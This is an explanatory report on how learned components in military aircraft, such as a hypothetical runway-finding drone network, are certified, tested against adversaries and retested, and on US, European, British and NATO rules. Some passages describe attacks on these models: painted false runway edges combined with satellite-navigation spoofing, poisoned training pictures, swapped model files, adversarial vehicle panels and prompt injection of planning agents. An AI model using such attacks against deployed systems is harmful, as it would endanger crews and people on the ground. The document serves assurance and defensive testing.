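A red-team report describes how a system performed against one group of attackers. An aircraft also needs formal approval before it enters service. Airworthiness means that people can operate the aircraft safely within its approved limits, so the reconnaissance drone could be airworthy even if it missed every tank. Qualification is the formal demonstration that a component meets its requirements for a stated use, and a target detector's requirements include finding the targets.

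Learned components fit badly into the existing rules for aircraft software, which rely on a written description of what the software does. The rules also barely cover enemy attacks, because safety engineers developed their methods for faults and bad weather.

### How an aircraft function gains approval

Imagine a military cargo drone that lands on short airstrips. A neural network finds the runway in the camera's picture, and the autopilot steers towards it. (The drone and its numbers are invented.)

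Approval starts with a hazard analysis, in which engineers work out how each function could fail and what would happen if it did. If the network signals that it hasn't detected the runway, the drone climbs away and tries again, which is a minor problem. If the network places the runway 20 metres to one side of its real position and gives no warning, the drone may land among parked vehicles. The engineers might class this second failure as hazardous.

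The severity of a failure determines how rare it has to be and how thoroughly developers have to check the software. These are the usual civil figures for large aeroplanes:

| Severity | Highest failure rate per flight hour | Software level | Code that the tests have to exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A | Every condition, shown to affect the result on its own |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | Every decision, both ways |
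| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | Every statement |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | No set amount |

The levels come from DO-178C, the standard that civil authorities accept for airborne software. According to the Aerospace Industries Association, developers assign them by how critical the software's function is. The levels are not failure rates, because software fails from design mistakes and nobody can run it long enough to measure a rate of one failure in a billion hours. Engineers can estimate how often a power supply will fail from records of similar parts, but for software DO-178C relies on evidence of careful development.

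Consider a conventional function that warns the operator if the drone is below 500 feet with its wheels up. At the highest level, the developers go through five steps:

1. They write the requirement, based on what the whole aircraft needs.
2. They break it into detailed requirements from which a programmer can write code.
3. They trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and the code back to a requirement.
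4. They write tests from the requirements, and measure which parts of the code the tests exercise.
5. People who did not write the requirements, code or tests review them.

The code should sound a warning when the drone is below 500 feet and its wheels are not locked down. Three tests are enough for level A. The warning should sound when the drone is low with its wheels up, but not when it is low with its wheels down or high with its wheels up. Comparing the first test with each of the others shows that each condition matters on its own. If a line of code never runs during the tests, either a test is missing or the line does something nobody asked for.

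### Military approval

A military aircraft goes through a similar analysis, but the approving body belongs to the organisation that wants to fly it. In the US Air Force, an official called the Technical Airworthiness Authority sets the standards and approves each aircraft's certification basis, the agreed set of criteria, standards, methods of compliance and exemptions. Programmes usually derive this basis from MIL-HDBK-516C, the Department of Defense's *Airworthiness Certification Criteria*, which covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and deals with computers and software in Section 15. The handbook is guidance, so a programme has to write the criteria it chooses into its own certification basis.

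According to GlobalSpec's *Airworthiness Certification Criteria*, the service keeps this responsibility even when it modifies an aircraft that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has already certified. Unlike a civil regulator approving an airliner, the US Air Force can accept a risk-based assessment using whatever data are available if the standard assessment isn't reasonably possible and there is a compelling military need to fly.

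### Where a neural network breaks the chain

Developers can write "find the runway" as a requirement, but they can't break it down into detailed rules about pixels, so the training data supply the rest. For example, a network learns where the edge of a snowy runway is from the edges people drew in snowy pictures. If the data include no such pictures, a reviewer reading the written requirements may not notice the gap. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer add in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that developers have little hope of tracing a requirement to the network's parameters.

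Measuring code coverage doesn't help much either. The code that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds, and Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test can cover 100 per cent of it. Coverage would still be 100 per cent if the developers swapped in parameters trained to recognise cats.

Changes are also harder to contain. An engineer who alters the wheels warning can identify the other functions that use the same values and retest them. Retraining the runway network to cope with snow could introduce errors over desert, so the whole network has to be retested.

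These problems matter least at level D, where DO-178C requires neither code coverage nor tracing to detailed requirements. A neural network therefore fits existing rules most easily when its failure would do little harm.

### Learning assurance step by step

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed learning assurance, which is planned evidence that the data, training and final model meet the requirements set for a learned component. EASA's concept paper of March 2024 describes a W-shaped process made of two Vs. The first V runs from requirements through data and training to a verified model, and the second covers putting that model into the aircraft's software and hardware and testing it there.

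In *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, Airbus defence engineers de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart apply the process to a hypothetical detector that a tanker aircraft would use to find F-15s and F-16s approaching to refuel. The same steps would work for the runway detector.

Developers first define the detector's operational design domain. In the tanker example, they divide "clear and cloudy sky" into four lighting conditions: sunny mornings, cloudy mornings, sunny afternoons and cloudy afternoons. This detail matters because developers derive the data requirements from the domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) applies a more systematic method to a neural-network version of a collision-avoidance system and reports a more detailed domain than others had defined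 for the same use.

De Cacqueray and colleagues require each lighting condition to supply 25 per cent of the pictures in most of the datasets, and 10 per cent of those pictures to show no receiver aircraft, so that the detector learns not to report one when it is absent. Flight-test videos don't cover the whole domain, so a simulator supplies the missing scenes. Average brightness determines each picture's lighting label, so bright sand under cloud may be mislabelled as sunshine. Because each lighting condition has an equal share of the pictures, an average score won't match the score in service if most flights take place on sunny mornings.

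During training, developers record the data, settings and software versions so that an investigator can trace a delivered model back to the run that produced it. EASA prefers to rely as little as possible on the training software. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, developers who want credit for a dependable training process must also qualify the tools.

They then verify the trained model on data it has not seen. EASA wants a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the model could do on new data. One simple bound, at 95 per cent confidence, is

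true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/0.05) / 2n)

where n is the number of independent test pictures. If the model gets 2 per cent of 10,000 pictures wrong, the bound is 2 + 1.2 = 3.2 per cent. It holds only for new pictures from the same conditions as the test pictures.

The performance measure also has to match the hazard. The tanker example sets a minimum mean average precision, which is reasonable for comparing detectors but does not measure how often dangerous errors occur. Suppose the cargo drone's network processes 10 pictures a second during a 60-second approach and gets 30 of the 600 wrong. The autopilot can smooth out scattered errors, but 30 in a row would steer the drone towards the wrong place for three seconds.

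Finally, developers check the model on the aircraft's computer. They may have trained it with 32-bit numbers, while the aircraft's processor uses 8-bit numbers, which allow only 256 values. Spread between −1 and 1, these values are about 0.008 apart. A confidence score of 0.699 would round to 0.702, so with a reporting threshold of 0.7, the system would report a detection that the original model rejected. Rounding inside the network can have larger effects, as it did in the AlphaDogfight contest. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that engineers have to make this check on the integrated system, because testing the software and hardware separately can't show whether the model still behaves as trained.

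For the runway detector, an approving authority might ask for this evidence:

| Step | Example requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | An unflagged sideways error of more than 10 metres is hazardous | Safety assessment, including any backup |
| Operational design domain | Daylight, paved strips 20 to 45 metres wide, no snow | Stated ranges, and a way to detect that the drone has left them |
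| Data | Pictures of every surface in every kind of light | Sources, label checks by a second person, and no airstrip in both the training and test sets |
| Training | Investigators can trace the delivered model to its data and settings | Version records and logs |
| Verification | Unflagged errors in at most 1 of 1,000 approaches | About 3,000 independent approaches without such an error, plus tests with noise, glare and a dirty lens |
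| Target hardware | Runway position within half a metre of the trained model's answer | The same pictures run on both computers, and DO-178C evidence for the code |
| Service | Operators notice if performance falls | Recorded pictures and outputs |

This evidence still falls far short of the target for hazardous failures, 1 in 10 million per flight hour. A hazardous failure also normally calls for level B software, and EASA will at first accept learned components only below levels A and B. The developers could add a conventional monitor, a form of runtime assurance, that compares the network's output with satellite navigation and a surveyed map. If the network's output is misleading in 1 of 1,000 approaches and the monitor misses 1 in 10,000 of those errors, the combined rate is 1 in 10 million approaches, which just meets the target at one approach per flight hour. The network could then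 have a lower software level, provided that it and the monitor fail independently.

### The civil rules in late 2026

None of the main civil documents on learned components is yet a finished rule or joint standard:

| Document | What it covers | Position |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Systems that assist or cooperate with people | Published in March 2024 as guidance |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 3 | Adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
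| EASA's rule proposal, NPA 2025-07 | General specifications for trustworthy AI | Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had yet to respond in September |
| FAA roadmap, Version I | Principles for assuring AI, with no detailed rules | Published in 2024 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Joint industry standard for developing learned components | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 |

EASA wrote its proposal in response to the European Union's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that a second proposal will apply the general text to particular parts of aviation. EASA had planned the second proposal for 2026, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, but it had not appeared by September. The first proposal covers systems that help or cooperate with people, so it would not cover the cargo drone if the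 drone landed without human oversight. EASA (2026) places such advanced automation in Proposed Issue 3.

The joint standard has also been delayed. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *Development and Assurance guidelines for Aeronautical Systems and Equipment* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of the European half of the committee, now gives 31 December 2026. The standard's first edition will cover only levels C and D, and only models trained on labelled examples before installation. A separate report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027, so developers of learned flight controllers like those that flew the X-62A will have to wait longer.

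EASA and the FAA disagree about what the evidence should focus on. EASA started with general guidance on the development process. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* favours learning from individual projects, and the agency worries that the joint standard emphasises process at the expense of the finished model. Bezzecchi and colleagues list the properties the FAA wants measured, including expected error, sensitivity to small input changes, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

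The FAA's approach has led to agreement in one case. Collins Aerospace trained a small network to recommend cruising altitudes, replacing a slower conventional calculation. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is level D. Collins and the FAA agreed that it would need evidence on the network's design, conditions of use, training data and test results. The case shows that a learned function can fit into existing procedures. But a poor altitude recommendation mostly wastes fuel, so the case is of little help in judging whether a network that lands a drone could also fit.

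Both kinds of evidence are useful to a military buyer. The buyer can measure a finished model's errors without knowing how the contractor worked, but guarding against backdoors also requires records of who could change the data and where it came from.

### What military authorities have issued

The US Air Force's two-page advisory *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) warns that learned components typically don't meet all the software expectations in Section 15 of MIL-HDBK-516C. Programmes that use them for safety-critical functions may therefore need special architectures and a tailored set of standards, which the advisory does not set out. These programmes should consult the service's airworthiness specialists early. Dayton Aerospace's *USAF Airworthiness Certification Library* still lists the advisory as current, alongside a November 2024 change to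 the handbook.

British guidance is newer and more specific. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) covers software that can affect an aircraft's flight path, engines or safety features. It recommends models that stay fixed after training, a defined operating domain, and conventional safety monitors to limit what the whole system can do. For a certified aircraft, the developer should raise a review item, formally asking the authority to agree how the developer will assure the AI. For smaller drones, the level of scrutiny depends on the risk to other people's lives.

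The notice also warns that AI can't feasibly be tested in all foreseeable conditions and that such testing is "no substitute for appropriate development assurance". Developers therefore can't make up for poor data records by flying more trials. However, the notice is not binding. The Military Aviation Authority's *MAA regulatory notices (RN)* (2014), an index last updated in August 2026, describes such notices as administrative.

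In the rest of Europe, each country regulates its own military aircraft, because EASA's legislation excludes them. De Cacqueray and colleagues explain that the European Defence Agency publishes common certification criteria, which national authorities can use to build a certification basis. They doubt that adding EASA's AI specifications to these criteria will be enough, and suggest new military standards for matters such as robustness in combat. The agency's white paper, *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), is meant as a foundation for such standards.

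In *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems*, Capdevila Llompart (2023) found that military work on certification rules lagged behind civil work. In *Enhancing Safety in Military Aviation*, Delgado-Aguilera Jurado, Ortolá Plaza and colleagues (2025) propose starting from MIL-HDBK-516C, DO-178C and EASA's papers, then comparing other standards with them one at a time. This would identify overlaps and omissions, but someone would still have to write the missing requirements. They note that most of the existing material concerns supervised learning in less critical systems.

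### An enemy in the safety analysis

The calculation for the cargo drone multiplied two failure rates, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. That is reasonable if glare causes the network to fail and a faulty receiver causes the monitor to fail, because the two rarely happen together. An enemy can cause both failures at once by painting a false runway edge and sending false satellite-navigation signals.

If an enemy attempts this on 1 in 10,000 approaches and succeeds half the time, attacks alone would cause hazardous failures on 1 in 20,000 approaches, which is 500 times the permitted rate. Attacks would probably become more frequent after a first success.

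Robustness requirements don't necessarily cover adversarial attacks. In the tanker example, the detector has to cope with different clouds and with a refuelling boom that hides part of the aircraft, but de Cacqueray and colleagues explicitly leave information security out of their study. Tests with random noise are a poor substitute for adversarial tests, because noise does far less harm than an attack of the same strength. The risk annex to the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* treats adversarial attacks as a serious danger in military uses, but it sets no test that a developer has to pass.

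The aviation security standard DO-326A describes how developers identify what an attacker could reach, work out which attacks could endanger the aircraft, add protections and check them. Its companion, DO-356A, includes "refutation", in which testers try to prove that the protections fail. The British notice already cites the next edition, DO-326B. According to RTCA's *June 2025 SC 216 Meeting Minutes* (2026), EASA was then revising its guidance to recognise the European equivalent, with no release date.

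These standards deal with what they call intentional unauthorised electronic interaction, a term that covers malware and forged data but leaves out physical attacks. How well they protect the runway detector depends on the attack:

- If an attacker replaces the model file through a maintenance laptop, the standards apply directly. Access controls and a digital signature on the file are suitable protections.
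- If an attacker poisons the training pictures on a contractor's server, the standards help only in part. They can lead the contractor to protect the server, but once the poisoned model exists, its signature will be valid because the contractor really did build it.
- If an attacker paints a false edge beside the runway, nobody has gained access to any electronic system. The camera and network are working as designed, so the standards offer no protection.

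DO-326A therefore closes only part of the gap, and it misses the attack that an enemy on the ground could carry out most easily. Civil regulators and standards bodies are working on the rest. EASA's proposal responds to the section of the AI Act that requires high-risk systems to be protected against data poisoning and adversarial examples. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* describes a draft European standard with criteria for judging such protections. In a conference paper, EASA (2026) asks how developers will detect and manage cyber threats after deployment, and EUROCAE's committee plans to publish a report on the information security of AI in aviation by the end of December. However, the AI Act and EASA's rules both exclude military aircraft, so a defence ministry would have to choose to adopt any of this.

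An authority could start by requiring the hazard analysis to include a threat model. Engineers would then assume that an attack is under way rather than estimate how often attacks occur. A requirement might read: "When an enemy has had two nights to alter the airstrip with ordinary paint, the drone lands off the runway in at most 1 of 100 approaches." Testers could check this with an adaptive attack in simulation, followed by a field trial with a random pattern as a control. This work could fit within the refutation tests in DO-356A if the authority extended them to physical inputs.

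The same assumption would affect the choice of monitor. Satellite navigation is a good check on the camera in bad weather but a weaker one in wartime, because the enemy can interfere with it from a distance. An inertial system, which tracks the drone's movement from its own acceleration and rotation, would be harder to deceive, but its position error grows with time. Engineers would have to show that it stays accurate enough until landing.

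## The decision to field a system and when to test it again

An airworthiness approval would let the reconnaissance drone fly, but someone still has to decide whether commanders should rely on its detector. The US system divides this work so that the people who build a system don't also judge it. For the imaginary drone, the division might look like this:

| Step | Who does it | Drone example |
|---|---|---|
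| Set the claim | The users and the people who write requirements | Two passes over a field find a parked vehicle 95 per cent of the time |
| Test it | The operational test agency of the service buying the drone | 100 passes in each field condition |
| Review the test | The Pentagon's operational test office, for programmes on its oversight list | Approve the test plan and judge the results |
| Decide, and accept the remaining risk | The milestone decision authority, who decides whether a programme moves to its next stage | Field the drone, reject it, or field it with limits |

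An assurance case connects these steps by setting out claims about the system, the evidence for them and the argument linking the two. At the miss rates in the invented field trial, two independent passes would find a plain vehicle 99 per cent of the time, a vehicle with a random panel 91 per cent, a vehicle under netting 80 per cent and a vehicle with an adversarial panel 64 per cent. The evidence therefore supports the claim only for plain vehicles.

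The deciding official could send the drone back for repair or approve a narrower claim, such as "the drone finds uncovered vehicles, but a clean pass does not show that a field is empty". The narrower claim protects people only if the crews know about it. The official should also accept a specific risk, such as missing one netted vehicle in five after two passes, because a commander cannot plan around a label like "medium risk". How much risk is tolerable depends on the use. A unit that sends a patrol to check each report can tolerate more errors than one that fires based on the reports.

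### What makes old evidence out of date

An approval rests on tests of one version, in stated conditions, against stated attacks. When any of these changes, some of the evidence lapses:

| Trigger | What still holds | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The test design and the stored images | The whole model, with new attacks on the new parameters, then a field trial |
| A new camera | The model's scores on the old camera's images | Flights with both cameras, with and without patterns on the vehicle |
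| A new enemy method | Results for vehicles without it | The new method, against the version in service |
| Memory that an agent has accumulated | Results for a fresh copy | The same tasks on a fresh copy and on one that has run for weeks |
| Age | Possibly all of it | A sample of the old tests, and the threat model |

A better average score after retraining can hide new faults. Suppose the old detector gets 930 of the 1,000 stored images right and the new one gets 950. It corrects 60 of the old errors but makes 40 new ones. If 30 of those 40 images show vehicles in snow, a unit in the mountains should keep the old version for the winter. Testers can find these new errors only by comparing the two versions' results image by image.

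A new enemy method is harder to notice, because nothing in the drone has changed. The loss of a drone or the publication of a new attack should prompt a test, but the enemy may keep a successful method secret. The unit can compare the drone's reports with vehicles it knows about from other sources. If the drone normally misses 10 of every 100 such vehicles, the unit might order a new test whenever it misses 16 or more. This rule would give a false alarm in about 4 per cent of checks, and would catch a rise in the true miss rate to 20 per cent about 87 per cent of the time. (Both figures assume independent misses.)

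A new version number is a poor trigger for retesting a planning agent because, as Richard and colleagues point out, memory can change the agent's behaviour while the number stays the same. Testers could copy the working agent each week, including its memory, and run a fixed set of tasks on the copy. They should not test the working agent itself, because the test documents would enter its memory.

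An expiry date on test evidence guards against changes that nobody has noticed. If the chance of an important unnoticed change is 5 per cent a month, the evidence has a 74 per cent chance of still applying after six months and a 54 per cent chance after a year. Nobody can measure that monthly chance precisely, so setting the date is a matter of judgement. The date should be earlier in a war, when the enemy is changing its methods quickly.

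### What manual 5000.101 requires

The Department of Defense's manual 5000.101 took effect on 9 December 2024 and applies to AI-enabled systems, including secret ones, however the department buys them. It requires each programme manager to write down the criteria that will trigger new operational or live-fire tests after fielding. The test strategy must list the measures that testers will re-evaluate when the system gains new sensors or data, or when the threat changes. It must also include a plan for monitoring changes in the design or the environment.

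If a model learns during the trial, the test plan has to state when and how often it does so. Test organisations must also support a way to return to an earlier version or a safer mode if the fielded system performs badly. For the drone, that means keeping the old model and its test results.

These provisions cover most of the triggers, but the manual sets no thresholds, so a programme manager under pressure could choose criteria that will rarely trigger a retest. The manual's December 2024 text excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI, so it has no equivalent list of required attacks for a planning agent built on a language model. But such an agent has more reasons to be retested than a drone detector, because it has memory and its model is updated frequently.

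### Deadlines in the 2026 defence act

The US Congress filled part of this gap in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires a department-wide security policy for AI. The policy must address prompt injection, model extraction, tampering and supply-chain attacks, and set standards for testing and monitoring. The list doesn't mention evasion, so a policy could cover every listed threat and still omit attacks such as a panel on a truck roof.

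*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), also from the US Congress, requires a security framework for contractors that covers data poisoning, model theft and adversarial tampering. It also requires a change to procurement rules so that contractors have to follow the framework. The department must weigh the framework's benefits against how much it would slow AI development.

The third provision, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), comes closest to a common test. It creates a team, led by the head of the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO), to write a standard framework for assessing models. The framework must include performance standards, test procedures and periods for validating models. Those periods could be used to limit how long test results count as evidence.

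| Section | Required step | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1533 | Set up the assessment team | 1 June 2026 |
| 1512 | Put the AI security policy into effect | 16 June 2026 |
| 1513 | Report progress on the contractor framework | 16 June 2026 |
| 1512 | Report on existing security practices and their gaps | 31 August 2026 |
| 1533 | Name lead organisations for different uses of AI | 1 January 2027 |
| 1533 | Finish the assessment framework | 1 June 2027 |
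| 1533 | Assess all major AI systems | 1 January 2028 |

The first four deadlines have passed. The department must send its reports and briefings to congressional committees, but these sections don't require it to publish them, so outsiders may not learn whether it met those deadlines. Under the later deadlines, agents can enter service well before the common framework exists.

Section 1533 also has two limits that matter for adversarial testing. A system counts as "major" only if it has at least 500 users a year, so a detector used by only a few dozen drone crews would be exempt from the compulsory assessment, however dangerous its errors. The law also does not name the operational test office as a member of the team, although the Secretary of Defense may add it.

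### The 30-day goal and the case for speed

The January 2026 AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, sets a much faster timetable. It directs CDAO to have the latest commercial models ready for deployment within 30 days of their public release. It lists testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers", and creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law.

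Manual 5000.101 is a department rule, so the board could presumably waive parts of it, such as the list of attacks in live-fire tests, but it could not waive tests that a statute requires. Anyone relying on a system with a waiver needs to know which tests were skipped, and the waiver should name the official who accepted the risk.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argues that delay also leads to deaths. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025 (Military Times, 2026). The strategy applies the same reasoning to AI, stating that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". It also calls for updates faster than the enemy can adapt.

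This argument has some merit. Newer language models have often resisted prompt injection better than older ones, so waiting can leave a headquarters with the more vulnerable agent. Frequent retraining can also stop a pattern that the enemy designed for last month's detector from working, although the retrained Go programs still lost to new attacks.

Whether to field before testing depends on how likely the enemy is to have a working attack. Suppose the detector now in service misses 25 of 100 vehicles. A new one misses 10, but would miss 60 if the enemy had a panel that defeats it. If q is the chance that the enemy has such a panel and uses it, the new detector's expected number of misses is

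10 × (1 − q) + 60 × q = 10 + 50q

This is below 25 if q is below 30 per cent. An army could reasonably field the new detector early if it thought q was 5 per cent, but would be foolish to do so at 50 per cent. A week of red-team work may be the cheapest way to narrow the range for q. The sum also treats every miss as equally bad and every decision as reversible, which isn't true of a system that chooses targets.

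Thirty days is enough for some tests. For a planning agent, testers might try 50 false reports, each in three contexts, with 20 runs per context for each of five starting memories. At ten minutes per run, with 100 running at once, these 15,000 runs would take 25 hours. A trial with staff officers is much harder to fit in because they need time to learn the system. The drone's field trial would also leave little spare time. Its specification requires 100 passes in each of six conditions, including empty ground. At 30 passes a day, that takes 20 days, leaving ten for the adaptive attack, analysis and any repairs.

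A fast programme could run the automated tests on every update and give the new version to one unit first, while the others keep the old one. It could run the slow trials only when the automated tests flag a change, and on a fixed date each year.

The strategy's measures don't encourage this. CDAO must track deployment speed, use and mission impact, and base future funding mainly on use and impact. Hegseth said the speed measures would become "the new benchmarks for programs across the department", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The unclassified text includes no measure of resistance to attack, so a team that spent two weeks on a red-team test would look slower and get no visible credit for the test.

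### Fewer people to check the tests

Congress created the operational test office in 1983, after failures that included the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* quotes him as saying that the office performed redundant and non-essential functions and slowed the delivery of weapons. His memo projected savings of $300 million a year.

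The order cut the office from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a June review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), shows that the number had risen to 45 by January 2026. (The review's breakdown by unit for May 2025 adds up to 89 posts rather than 126, perhaps because it leaves out units that the reorganisation abolished.) The oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025.

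Before the cuts, the office had about two programmes for each civilian post. It had almost six per post when it was down to 30 posts, and it has almost four now that it has 45. These ratios understate the change in one respect, because the order also ended contractor support. The cuts only partly explain why the list of programmes is smaller. Military Times reports that GAO also found programmes that had finished testing, merged or ended.

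Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they didn't know well, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. Military Times lists electronic warfare among the gaps in expertise, which matters for any trial that combines jamming with attacks on a model. The office's cyber programme fared better, falling from ten posts to five but recovering to nine by January.

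GAO identified a risk but did not report any fielded weapon with a fault that the old office would have caught. Such a case would be hard to find, because fewer testers document fewer faults. The staff who warned of the risk had an interest in the office's size, but GAO's figures on posts and programmes don't depend on their opinions.

A faster route for buying weapons, the "middle tier", makes the shortage more serious. Only 15 of its roughly 110 programmes were on the oversight list in February 2026, and staff feared that the services could use the route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. The manual still applies to an AI system outside the list, but the service buying it can test it without the central office approving the plan.

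Critics in Congress want the cuts reversed. In an August letter to Hegseth, Senator Warren and other members of the armed services committees wrote that the department had produced no analysis to justify the cuts (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They also objected that the testing office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July. Without those reports, outsiders are less likely to learn which systems had weaknesses or which tests the department skipped.

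Both sides could accept an earlier role for testers. In December 2025 GAO recommended that testers help plan programmes from the start and test in short cycles, which could speed up development as well as catch faults. The department fully agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations and partly with five. According to the letter, it had acted on none of them by August.

CDAO is also short of staff. A GAO review published on 14 October found that, as of February, the office had filled three of ten posts for overseeing responsible AI (Military Times, 2026). In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were unfinished. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation, though the department later accepted GAO's recommendation to address them. CDAO has other staff who work on testing, but it must also lead the assessment team that section 1533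 created.

### The unfinished 2027 act

Both chambers of Congress have drafted further rules, but none was law as of early December 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version would make the operational test office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons and military AI work against "adaptive adversaries". Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) also reports that the administration had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The committee's version would also require records of how a system selected its targets, which would help investigators tell an attack from an ordinary error.

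The House version does more to help new models into service. It contains a framework for rapid deployment, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) sees the same difference across the two bills, with the House friendlier to industry and the Senate at times more rigid.

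Both versions would have the department collect reports of AI failures. The Senate's repository would include near misses, and the House programme would cover vulnerabilities and their repair. Shared reports could prompt a test when no single unit has much evidence. For example, three units might each notice two odd misses near the same kind of netting, and the six misses together would be a reason to test.

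MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, after the Senate failed to open debate on its own. In November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the act's future uncertain, mainly because of disputes over spending and Iran. By early December, negotiators expected to release a final text within days, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Until that text is released, nobody outside the talks can know which testing provisions remain.

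### European, British and NATO rules

The European Defence Agency's white paper on trustworthy AI does not specify any adversarial tests and is not binding on governments. A national authority could turn it into a requirement by writing specific attacks and pass marks into a contract.

Britain has a firmer policy on dependable AI in the defence ministry's JSP 936. The first part of a Joint Service Publication normally contains direction that the ministry's staff must follow, and the second contains guidance. But JSP 936 is general policy for all of defence, so each project still needs its own threat model and pass marks. The ministry also relies on Responsible AI Senior Officers. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) covers their work, and the ministry describes the findings as the start of a longer effort. Naming a senior officer makes it clearer who answers for a decision,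 but that officer needs good test evidence to make it well.

NATO's principles for responsible AI, which its members adopted in 2021, call for testing a system's safety, security and robustness throughout its life. This supports retesting, but the principles are political commitments and do not specify which attacks to test against. NATO's revised AI strategy of 2024 aims for a shared testing capability, while members continue to approve their own weapons.

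The Pentagon's manual is more specific than the white paper or NATO's principles because it lists attacks that live-fire tests must include. An ally that bought the American drone could reuse the test results only if they came with the model version, the threat model and the test date. It would have to repeat at least part of the field trial if its aircraft carried a different camera or its likely enemy used different netting.
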